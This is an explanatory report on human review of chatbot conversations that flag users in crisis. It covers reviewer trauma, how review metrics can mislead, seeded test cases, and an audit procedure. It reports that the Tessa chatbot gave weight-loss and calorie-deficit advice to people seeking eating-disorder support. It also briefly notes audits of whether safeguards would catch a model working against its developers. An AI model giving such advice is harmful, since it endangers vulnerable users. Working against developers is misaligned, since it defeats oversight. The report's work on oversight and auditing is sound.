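Secondary traumatic stress has much the same symptoms as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive memories, nightmares and constant alertness to threats, but comes from learning of a traumatic event second-hand. The current American diagnostic manual recognises that repeated or extreme exposure to details of traumatic events can cause PTSD itself, according to *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024). *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts* distinguishes secondary traumatic stress from vicarious trauma, a harmful change in how people see themselves, others and the world.

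Distress and burnout often occur together. Duran and Woodhams (2022), in *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles*, interviewed 40 people who analyse serious crimes for the police and similar agencies, often from written statements. About half slept badly. One stopped keeping a charging cable beside the bed, fearing that a burglar would use it as a noose.

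Burnout comes from chronic stress at work. Its usual signs are exhaustion, indifference towards the job and a feeling of achieving nothing. It can develop without exposure to disturbing material, so it can also affect people who rate chatbot answers all day. The Project Lily contractor complained of repetitive work and contradictory guidelines, which lead to burnout more than to trauma.

Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do but lacking the power to do it. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984 to describe nurses whose hospitals kept them from doing what they thought was right. A reviewer may feel it when she recommends calling the police and a manager refuses. OpenAI employees were reportedly in that position when they urged the company to alert the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar.

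People who rate answers may have even less power. According to Tom's Hardware, many of the users whose chats reach Project Lily ask ChatGPT to keep the contents secret. A contractor who reads one of these chats doesn't know who wrote it. She can only score the reply, unless the project gives her a way to raise an alarm.

A week off may relieve exhaustion, but it won't change a decision that a reviewer believes will get someone killed. A company therefore needs to find out which problem its staff have before it chooses a wellness benefit such as a meditation app.

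### What studies of moderators have found

Content moderators, who check posts on social media and other platforms, are the closest large group to chat log reviewers that researchers have studied. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The high response rate reduces the risk that the most distressed moderators are overrepresented, as they may be in an open online survey.

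The survey included ten questions about distress in the past week, with a total score from 0 to 40. Just over 24 per cent of the moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range, compared with 17 per cent in a study of students. A third of the moderators scored 13 or more, a level that suggests depression. Their average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier study of the general population. Neither comparison group matches the moderators, who were mostly young men in Asia, so the differences don't show how much of their distress came from the work.

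Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher on distress than those who saw it rarely or never. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as the rarely-or-never group. This suggests that daily exposure causes most of the harm, but the causation could also run the other way, because the survey asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing. Sixteen of the 46 people with daily exposure still had healthy or low distress scores.

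*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs who took part in its resilience training. Their secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, which counts as low. Between the first three months of employment and months 11 to 16, burnout rose by about one point and satisfaction from helping others fell by about one and a half points.

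These results are more encouraging than the survey's, but TaskUs employs all the authors, and the study had no control group. Only 131 moderators completed the third questionnaire. The published averages imply that the other 180 had averaged 19.4 for burnout on the second questionnaire, compared with 17.7 for those who stayed in the study. Some of the 180 had joined the company too late to take the third. But if others quit because they were burnt out, the final averages would make the work look less harmful than it is.

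### What studies of crisis-line workers have found

Crisis-line workers deal with conversations much like those on a safety desk, but most are volunteers who work few hours. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, a systematic review, found results that vary enormously with the measure, so they can't be combined into a single burnout rate. In one study, 54 per cent of volunteers had felt burned out at some point while working on the line. In another, only 6 per cent had moderate or high emotional exhaustion. A third found symptoms of compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to empathise or help, in 77 per cent, and a fourth found that 22 per cent met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder.

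Kitchingman and colleagues questioned 110 workers at Lifeline Australia before a shift, immediately afterwards and a week later. About 81 per cent of those on shift during the recruitment period took part. A significant share reported distress that interfered with their daily lives. Everyone in the study worked on the crisis line, so it can't show how much of this distress they would have had without this job. The study also excluded anyone who worked more than one shift a week, so it provides little evidence about full-time work.

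*Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders* (Lee-Cheong, Alaverdashvili and colleagues, 2025) found relatively high burnout among 136 Canadian responders. Those who were younger, less experienced or working overnight shifts seemed to do worse. But the survey took place during the pandemic, and only 22 of the 72 centres approached had staff who took part. Two managers declined because they felt too burnt out, so the survey may have missed some of the worst cases.

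A full-time safety reviewer is exposed to distressing material as often as the moderators are, and the conversations she reads are like those on crisis lines. If the 24 per cent rate from the moderator survey applied to the 12 reviewers, about three of them would be in moderate-to-severe distress at any time. A company could reasonably use that rate for planning until it has measured its own staff.

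### How far the findings carry over to text

Text should be easier to bear than images or audio because reviewers don't see blood or hear screams. Woodhams and Duran expect video with sound to be riskier than either sight or sound alone, because it leaves more sensory detail in memory. This is an untested hypothesis.

Readers can still picture the scenes a text describes. Of the 40 people whom Duran and Woodhams interviewed, 22 imagined the scene from the victim's viewpoint, some of them also from their own, and seven said they didn't picture it at all. Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, found that staff reacted strongly to victims' displays of emotion and to material that resembled their own lives, both of which can appear in a transcript.

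Reviewers also spend longer on each person than moderators do. Moderators often decide within 10 to 30 seconds, while a reviewer on the invented service spends ten minutes reading one user's words and may then open months of earlier conversations. Theories of trauma differ on how this affects intrusive memories. In one theory, thinking hard about the material puts it in context and makes such memories less likely. In another, it creates more associations that can bring the memory back.

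There is little direct evidence about distress among people who read text for AI companies, and most of it comes from journalists. In 2023 Perrigo described a Kenyan worker who had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage while labelling text for OpenAI. In September 2025 Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for child sexual abuse content. These accounts show that reading text can disturb reviewers, but they don't show how often it makes them ill.

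Safety reviewers can sometimes help the person they are reading about, which moderators who delete videos usually can't. *Experiences and wellbeing of Samaritans crisis line volunteers in Ireland* reports that volunteers get satisfaction from helping, but that anonymity leaves them with little control and uncertain outcomes. Safety reviewers face the same uncertainty, and they get the satisfaction only if their company lets them act and tells them what happened.

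### What moderators have claimed in court

In May 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. More than 11,000 people were due at least $1,000 each, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. The company also promised counselling and tools to mute videos or show them in black and white. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the work had made the moderators ill.

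In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and its contractors. Medical reports that became public in December 2024 covered 144 of them, and the psychiatrist who assessed them rated 81 per cent as having severe PTSD or worse. This rate can't be generalized to all moderators, because all 144 were suing and had volunteered for the assessment. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the claims against Meta could proceed in the country, but by the end of that year the courts had not decided whether the company was liable.

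A Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental illness came from the job, as Spence and DeMarco note. Doctors in Barcelona have also published a case of PTSD in a moderator (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024, *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*). Employers can no longer plausibly claim that nobody warned them of the risk, although one ruling and one case report can't show how common the illness is.

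### Which protective measures have evidence behind them

Protection can start before a reviewer's first day. TaskUs tells applicants what they will see and gives them a psychological screening test. The warning costs nothing and lets people decline the job. The screening is harder to justify because Savio and colleagues had no unscreened group for comparison. There seems to be little reason to reject everyone with a history of trauma. Among professionals who help trauma victims directly, that history raised the risk of secondary traumatic stress only slightly, and some experts think the extra risk shrinks once a person has recovered.

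Limits on exposure fit the survey evidence best, but they are expensive. If each reviewer on the invented service read flags only one day a week, the desk would need about 60 people instead of 12. Most of them would need other work for the other four days, and they would get less practice at hard cases. A more realistic plan is to give every reviewer at least one day a week without flags, spent on training, record-keeping and checking the detector. Since 12 reviewers can cover only two seats, the company would have to hire more people or take some of the time for this work from the quieter hours at the desk.

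Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring images reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing their work, but tools that make images less vivid don't help with text. The closest equivalent for a transcript is a summary, which would spare the reviewer some details but might also omit an important line, such as one about getting papers in order. Showing reviewers cheerful pictures during breaks seems a poor substitute, since moderators with more than two years' experience in one study reported more stress after seeing cute or awe-inspiring images.

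Reviewers should also have some control over their queue. Twelve of the people Duran and Woodhams interviewed avoided cases that resembled their own lives, such as crimes against children after they had become parents. Some valued a warning from a colleague before they opened a bad case. Review software could offer a topic warning and a button that passes the case to someone else, without showing the risk score. It would have to check every conversation in a mixed queue for graphic material, or the warnings would reveal which ones the detector had flagged. The button works only if someone else is free, so a desk with one reviewer on duty can't really offer it.

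There is better evidence for talking to colleagues than for formal debriefing. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which applies research on moderators to people who test AI systems, cites a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues had less distress. A 2002 Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues found that a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event did not prevent PTSD, and in one trial it seemed to make matters worse. Those trials involved people who had lived through the event, so the result may not apply to reviewers. Still, it is a reason to make talking after a hard case easy and voluntary.

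The evidence for counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Sixty-one per cent said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. Moderators who worried about confidentiality had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing. Distressed people may worry more, but reviewers would have good reason to worry if their counsellor reported to their manager. The company should pay an outside provider and receive only the total number of sessions.

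Telling reviewers how their cases turned out would cost little, but it is untested. Duran and Woodhams suggest telling analysts when a prosecution succeeds, because it confirms that their work helped someone. A chat company could tell a reviewer that a user's sister answered the phone, or that the police found no danger. Some of the news will be terrible, so reviewers should be able to choose whether to hear it, and a supervisor should deliver the worst news in person.

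The most direct remedy for moral distress is to give reviewers the authority to act. The rubric already lets a reviewer call emergency services on her own if no shift lead answers. When a manager overrules her, she should also be able to appeal to someone outside that manager's team.

### How companies undo these protections

Outsourcing can separate the company that sets the work from the people who suffer its effects. According to The Insider, OpenAI's Project Lily contractors get their work from Mercor through a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles. A contractor who can't sleep may not know which of the three companies to ask for help, and each can assume that another is responsible. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a moderator without adequate health insurance who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Higher hourly pay would have helped her, as would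 a contract that included health cover and didn't end when she fell ill.

Secrecy agreements remove another source of support. The analysts whom Duran and Woodhams interviewed kept the details of cases from friends and family, and more than half named colleagues as their best support. A contractor who works alone at home may have no colleagues to talk to. Reviewers must protect users' privacy, but an agreement can forbid them to identify anyone while explicitly allowing them to discuss the work with a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

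Speed targets can keep reviewers from using counselling, even when it is good. Twenty-eight of the 40 analysts felt pressure to meet deadlines, and some had no time to use the support their employers offered. The Kenyan workers in Perrigo's investigation said that demands for productivity made counselling sessions rare. At TaskUs, by contrast, sessions took place during paid working hours and attendance was 80 to 90 per cent. A company that counts cases per hour should therefore exclude counselling time from the rate, so that attending a session does not lower a reviewer's score.

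### What turnover costs a small desk

Suppose that 40 per cent of the invented service's 12 reviewers leave each year. The company takes nine weeks to hire a replacement and eight to train one, so each departure leaves a gap of 17 weeks, or 476 hours at 28 desk hours a week. The table compares this service with one that has the Veterans Crisis Line's turnover of 18 per cent. Replacing a reviewer costs $21,000, as in the earlier budget.

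| Turnover per year | People leaving | Seat hours lost | Share of the year with one of two seats empty | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2.2 | 1,030 | 12% | $45,000 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 2,285 | 26% | $101,000 |

At 40 per cent turnover, one seat is empty for about 44 hours a week, or five to six eight-hour shifts. A reviewer working alone during one of these shifts handles six flags an hour while about eight arrive, so roughly 17 are waiting by the end. Even if two people then take over, the last flag will wait more than an hour.

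The remaining reviewers could cover the gap by each working about four extra hours a week. The number of distressing conversations each one reads would rise by about 15 per cent, and they would probably work more nights, which could lead more of them to leave. The alternative is to fund between 13 and 14 posts so that 12 trained people are at work.

Cutting turnover from 40 to 18 per cent would save about $55,000 a year in replacement costs, more than the $35,000 that the earlier budget set aside for counselling. Counselling alone probably could not cut turnover that much, since people also leave because of pay, night shifts and insecure contracts. The loss of experience is harder to price. With steady turnover of 40 per cent, about a third of the reviewers would have been in the job for less than a year, and in the Canadian survey the less experienced responders seemed to be struggling most.

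## Testing whether the review works

The invented service could truthfully advertise that its detector catches 95 per cent of real cases and that reviewers open 99 per cent of flags within an hour. Suppose reviewers recognise nine in ten of the real cases they open, and staff reach the right person in time in six in ten of those. Of 100 real cases a day, the software flags 95, reviewers recognise about 86, and about 51 end in timely help. A manager or regulator should ask for that last number first, because a company can improve all the earlier ones without helping more people.

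Most services will struggle to measure directly whether the review works, since they often don't learn what happened to a user. An auditor therefore has to combine several measures, and a company can distort each of them, sometimes unintentionally.

### Seven measures and how they mislead

| Measure | How it can look too good | What else to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in a blinded random sample | The company narrows its definition of a real case, or leaves out nights and rarer languages | A definition fixed before sampling, and the number of conversations read |
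| Time from message to action | The clock starts at the flag, or stops when a reviewer opens the case | The share of all known real cases in which help arrived within an hour |
| Backlog by hour | Staff rush to close cases before the count, or the company raises the threshold | Counts for every hour of the week |
| Agreement between reviewers | Both saw the same risk score, or nearly all the cases were harmless | Kappa and raw counts from independent readings |
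| Reversals on appeal | The company makes appeals difficult or rejects them as invalid | Appeals received, decided and reversed |
| Share of recommendations overruled | Reviewers stop recommending what managers always refuse | Written reasons, and what happened afterwards |
| Faults fixed because of review | Staff count trivial corrections | A retest showing that the fault has gone |

Response times are easy to misread when they leave out users whom staff never reached. If staff reached 60 of 100 users, after a median of 40 minutes, the median covers only those 60.

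The way a company combines its figures can also hide delays. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains the median times in the company's report under the EU's law on online services. For a broad category of content, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose three subcategories have medians of 2, 3 and 48 hours, and 970 of the 1,000 reports fall in the slowest. The category's median would be 3 hours, although at least 485 reports took 48 hours or more. OpenAI also enters "0 hours" for any median between 1 and 30 minutes, although a delay of that length could matter to someone who has just taken an overdose. The company discloses both conventions, but a reader who opens only the spreadsheet could miss them.

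The measured size of a backlog depends on the time of the count. On the busy night described earlier, two reviewers left 33 flags waiting at 7 a.m., and the day shift cleared them by mid-afternoon, so a daily count at 5 p.m. would miss a backlog like this one.

The reversal rate for appeals depends on whether it is calculated from all appeals received or only those decided. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Automattic, the company that runs WordPress.com, covers appeals by people who reported content and then contested the company's decision. Automattic approved 1 appeal, rejected 8 and classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. It therefore reversed 11 per cent of the appeals it decided, but less than 1 per cent of those it received.

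Reversals on appeal also can't reveal the cases a safety desk missed. A banned user may appeal, but a suicidal user whose case a reviewer closed never learns that there was a decision.

A low share of overruled recommendations is just as ambiguous. If managers refuse nine of a desk's first ten recommendations, reviewers may make only one the next month. If managers accept that one, the overruled share falls from 90% to zero. An auditor should read the refused cases and ask reviewers what they have stopped recommending. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* reports that investigators at OpenAI openly pushed for more police referrals, so the disagreement was at least visible inside the company.

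### Seeded cases

A company can add test conversations, called seeded cases, to the queue to measure how often its reviewers miss danger. Airports have long tested their screeners in a similar way. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to project a threat into 2.9 per cent of bags. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better when testers tried to smuggle real weapons and dummy bombs past them, so the projected images measure a relevant skill.

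Screeners found only 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected images. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners sometimes recognise them as fake. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of seeded cases will therefore probably catch fewer than 90 per cent of real ones.

Seeds for a review desk can have the same weakness, especially if staff write tidy conversations in which the user states a plan, a method and a time. Better seeds come from real cases that the detector or a reviewer missed, with enough details changed to protect the user. The case of the woman who had put her papers in order would make a good seed. Some seeds should be harmless, such as a novelist's murder scene, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by escalating everything. The company also has to replace seeds that everyone recognises. Buser and colleagues advise airports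 to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

A small number of seeds gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99. The lower end is the true rate at which reviewers would catch 18 or more only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which they would catch 18 or fewer equally rarely.

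| Seeds | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

The invented service's reviewers read 234 conversations a day, including the random sample and near misses. Adding 7 seeds a day, or about 3 per cent, takes a little over an hour of reading. After a month the company has 210 results, enough for a useful estimate of the whole desk's performance.

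Twenty seeded transcripts per reviewer are not nearly enough to judge individuals. If all 12 reviewers catch 90 per cent of seeds on average, there is still an 82 per cent chance that at least one will catch 16 or fewer out of 20 and look much worse than the rest. At the airport, screeners needed an average of 214 tests each before their scores reached a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least that level before a score has consequences for anyone. At 7 seeds a day shared among the 12 reviewers, each would need about a year to complete 214, and the right number for transcripts could be quite different.

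The software should tell the reviewer that a case was a seed after she has recorded her decision but before she phones anyone. Reviewers should know that seeds exist, as the airport's screeners did, and should treat every case as real until the software tells them otherwise. A reviewer who suspects that an alarming conversation is a test may be slow to act on a real one.

Seeded chats in the review queue don't test the detector or the call to a user's emergency contact. To test both, an auditor can open an ordinary account, list a colleague as the emergency contact, and write the messages of a user in danger. If the colleague gets the call, every step from detection to the call has worked at least once. The auditor needs someone at the company who can stop the test before a reviewer sends an ambulance.

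### Estimating misses from two checks

A company can also estimate how many cases it misses by comparing two independent checks of the same conversations. Suppose the first check finds 80 real cases, the second finds 60, and 48 of these are the same. The first check therefore caught 48 of the second's 60 cases, or 80 per cent. If it catches 80 per cent of all cases, and it found 80, there must be about 100. The general formula is

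estimated total = (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) / cases found by both.

If one check finds 80 cases, another finds 60, and 48 of these appear in both, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together the checks found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different cases, so about 8 were missed by both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

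Even if the checks are independent, chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 8 cases in either direction. Someone also has to confirm each case before the total is estimated. Ten false alarms flagged only by the first check would raise its count to 90 and the estimate to 112.

The estimate is too low if both checks miss the same kinds of cases. Suppose there are really 150 cases, but both checks miss 50 of them because the users write as obliquely as the woman with her papers in order. The checks still find 80 and 60 cases, with 48 in common, so the formula gives 100. They have missed 58 cases, rather than the 8 that the estimate implies. A milder version of this problem is probably common, because almost any check can easily find a message that openly mentions suicide.

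Two language models with similar training are therefore a poor pair. A detector and a group of clinicians who read the same conversations without seeing its scores would be better, although both may still miss a private code. The estimate will be too high if one check works mainly in English and the other mainly in Spanish, because they will flag few of the same cases.

### The Tessa chatbot

Test results apply only to the software that someone tested. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association shut down its chatbot, Tessa, after an outsider showed that it was giving weight-loss advice.

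The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from NEDA. The team limited it to prewritten answers because they didn't think AI was ready for these users, and they tested and studied that version. But in 2022, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa free of charge, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, which allowed Tessa to write answers that no psychologist had seen.

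The first known complaint came that October. Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder organisation, had screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. NEDA passed them on, and the text soon disappeared. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, says the text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. Rauws also says NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

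Meanwhile, NEDA was closing its human helpline. Thompson told its volunteers in March 2023 that the organisation would turn to Tessa, which she called "moderated" and "fully automated". In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It eventually told her to lose one to two pounds a week and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Tessa also recommended measuring body fat with calipers, according to AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*.

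*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA initially dismissed the complaint and later deleted its statement. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA's plan to replace the helpline had become public less than a week earlier.

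According to Futurism, Thompson told the Wall Street Journal that Cass had not consulted NEDA about the upgrade. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Both organisations apologised.

In the statements Michigan Public quotes, neither side names anyone who regularly read Tessa's conversations. A detector for users in crisis wouldn't have helped, because Maxwell was asking calm questions, but reading a small random sample of conversations might have. If 5 per cent of conversations contained dieting advice, someone reading 60 chosen at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. The actual percentage isn't public.

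NEDA and Cass could have used the October complaint to test the review by searching Tessa's other conversations for similar advice, instead of only removing the text. A contract for an outside chatbot should require the operator to announce any change in how the chatbot produces answers, and should specify who repeats the safety tests before users see the new version.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

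Thompson's word "moderated" may have reassured people more than Tessa's supervision justified. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is a general danger. He surveyed 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws.

He writes that most research suggests people can't do what these policies require. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and can't reliably combine an algorithm's output with other information. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning can even make people trust wrong answers more.

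Green's second objection is that the policies still make flawed algorithms acceptable. An agency can praise its software as more accurate than people, point to human oversight when critics ask about errors, and blame the employee if something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and his commander were disciplined, rather than the chief and vendors who had chosen and supplied the system.

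A chat company could do the same. Because "trained reviewers" are watching, it might release a model it would otherwise have held back, and later blame the reviewer who closed a case at 4 a.m.

Oversight can fail because of conditions that a company can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four requirements for an effective overseer. She needs the power to prevent the harm, enough information to know when and how to act, enough self-control to carry out her decision, and the intention to prevent the harm. A reviewer who can't contact anyone lacks the power, and one who sees a single message without its context lacks the information. Exhaustion can undermine her self-control, and a bonus for speed can undermine her intention to prevent harm.

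Reviewing chats also differs from the work Green discusses, in which people must correct predictions that software often makes better than they do. A chat reviewer reads the conversation itself, may well interpret it better than the detector does, and can phone a user's sister. If the invented service closed its review desk, 86 cases a day that reviewers now recognise would get only an automatic message.

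This is a convincing reason to employ reviewers, but it doesn't show that having them makes a chatbot safe. Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight, and he accepts that better design could improve it, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He wants institutions to prove with experiments that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit that evidence for public approval. He argues that even perfect oversight can't justify a system that nobody should use. A companion app that made children dependent on it would be harmful even if its crisis desk identified every suicidal user.

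Green's demand for evidence seems right for chat services too. A company that cites human review as a reason to trust its product should publish how often that review misses a real case.

### Signs that oversight is failing

An auditor can find some failures in a company's records before running any test. One of the most serious is raising the threshold to match how much the staff can review. If the invented service moved its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, flags would fall from 194 to 100 a day, precision would rise from 49 to 80 per cent, and waits would get shorter. Everything the desk normally measures would improve, but the detector would miss 20 cases a day instead of 5. The Ash audit also raised a threshold because its clinicians had too much to read, but it checked what the stricter setting would have dropped. An auditor should ask for that check whenever a company has changed a threshold.

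The rota should name one person responsible for alerts at every hour of the week, and the auditor can test this by ringing that person at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. A weekend alert sent to a shared mailbox may go unhandled until Monday.

A decision made within seconds is suspicious if the conversation is long. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word transcript takes eight minutes to read, so a reviewer who closes it after 15 seconds has read about 60 words. That is sometimes enough to recognise a joke, but if a team closes most of its long conversations this fast, its reviewers are probably approving the software's assessment without checking it.

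Reviewers may also lack, in practice, the authority that the written procedure gives them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, some employees reportedly wanted to warn the police but could not make it happen. An auditor should speak to reviewers without their managers present and ask what happened the last time they disagreed with a decision.

Finally, the review team shouldn't be the only one running the tests. A head of desk who chooses the sample, writes the seeds and decides what counts as a miss can produce a good result without reporting anything false.

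### Internal audits, outside audits and public reports

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of auditing oversight. The first is a checklist, which might ask whether staff have had training on automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. Both questions come from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and medicine. A checklist is cheap, but a review team could pass it and still miss half its cases. The second is to test whether people actually detect errors and intervene, which costs more and needs researchers who know how to run such studies. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible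 one, which is a good reason to set the pass mark before the test.

Internal auditors can read the logs and repeat their tests every week, but their employer may not welcome bad results, so they should report to someone who doesn't run the desk. Company staff did most of the work on the Ash audit, which shows that an internal team can publish its own failures in useful detail.

Outsiders usually have to work with test accounts. In October 2026 Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published the results of more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. According to the L.A. Times, the chatbot refused sexual role play as promised, and clinicians considered much of its crisis wording sound. But many conversations that should have ended in a referral to professional help did not. The institute, which gets part of its funding from industry, rated the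 product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. OpenAI should be able to use its own logs to settle its dispute with the institute over when each account's parental controls became active.

In an earlier test of user reporting, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU form to report 20 harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. After two weeks it had received one reply, which took seven days and didn't identify the report it answered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. All the reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case. Staff may also have read reports they didn't answer, but a real child who got no reply couldn't have known whether anyone had read the report. The European Commission was then considering whether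 to put ChatGPT under stricter transparency rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*).

An outside auditor with inside access would combine the advantages of external and internal auditing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models, training data and monitoring systems. They are to examine how the models behave and whether safeguards would catch a model working against its developers. None of the assignments ITPro describes covers the staff who read users' chats, but OpenAI could give auditors of that work similar access, with strict confidentiality rules.

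Such an auditor also needs a rule for missing records. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions up to August 2025. It decided some of these cases in the user's favour because the platform hadn't sent the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. If a post was still online, the centre could review it through the user's link, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025), but an auditor has no such link to a private chat. Counting every case with no record as a failure would give the company a reason to keep complete files, though the auditor should list these cases separately from proven misses.

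Public reports let everyone see the results, but the company usually chooses the figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child safety reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases, 146 government requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. These counts don't show how many dangerous conversations OpenAI missed. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, which is supposed to cover how effective its safeguards are. But Rijo points out that the company has promised only "meaningful findings", which leaves it to decide what is meaningful.

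### An audit procedure

The procedure below uses records, tests and published results as evidence. For the invented service, reading 600 unflagged conversations, 200 closed cases and 200 seeds would take about 170 hours. Even at $100 an hour, that is $17,000, less than 1 per cent of the desk's annual budget. Planning, test accounts and analysis would add to that cost.

1. Before looking at any data, write down what counts as a real case, what counts as help, and how many misses are acceptable.
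2. Trace the path from a user's message to a person who can help, and find out who is responsible for each step at every hour of the week.
3. Collect the records of changes to the chatbot, detector and thresholds, along with hourly backlogs and overruled recommendations. Check what testing followed each change.
4. Draw at least 600 unflagged conversations and 200 closed cases at random. Have clinicians from outside the desk read them without seeing the scores or earlier decisions.
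5. Place at least 200 seeds in the queue over a month, including harmless and oblique ones, and report the result with its confidence interval.
6. Run test conversations through ordinary accounts, some of them at night and in less common languages. Time each one from the first dangerous message to the moment the emergency contact's phone rings.
7. Compare two different checks of the same conversations to estimate the total number of cases, and add what the random sample reveals about shared blind spots.
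8. Follow up a sample of real cases to see whether help arrived. Include the harm done by false alarms, such as needless police visits, since *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts risks from human intervention among those that oversight should reduce.
9. Publish the counts, the size of each sample and the faults found. Give each fault an owner and a deadline, retest it after the repair, and repeat the relevant steps whenever the chatbot, detector, threshold or staffing changes.
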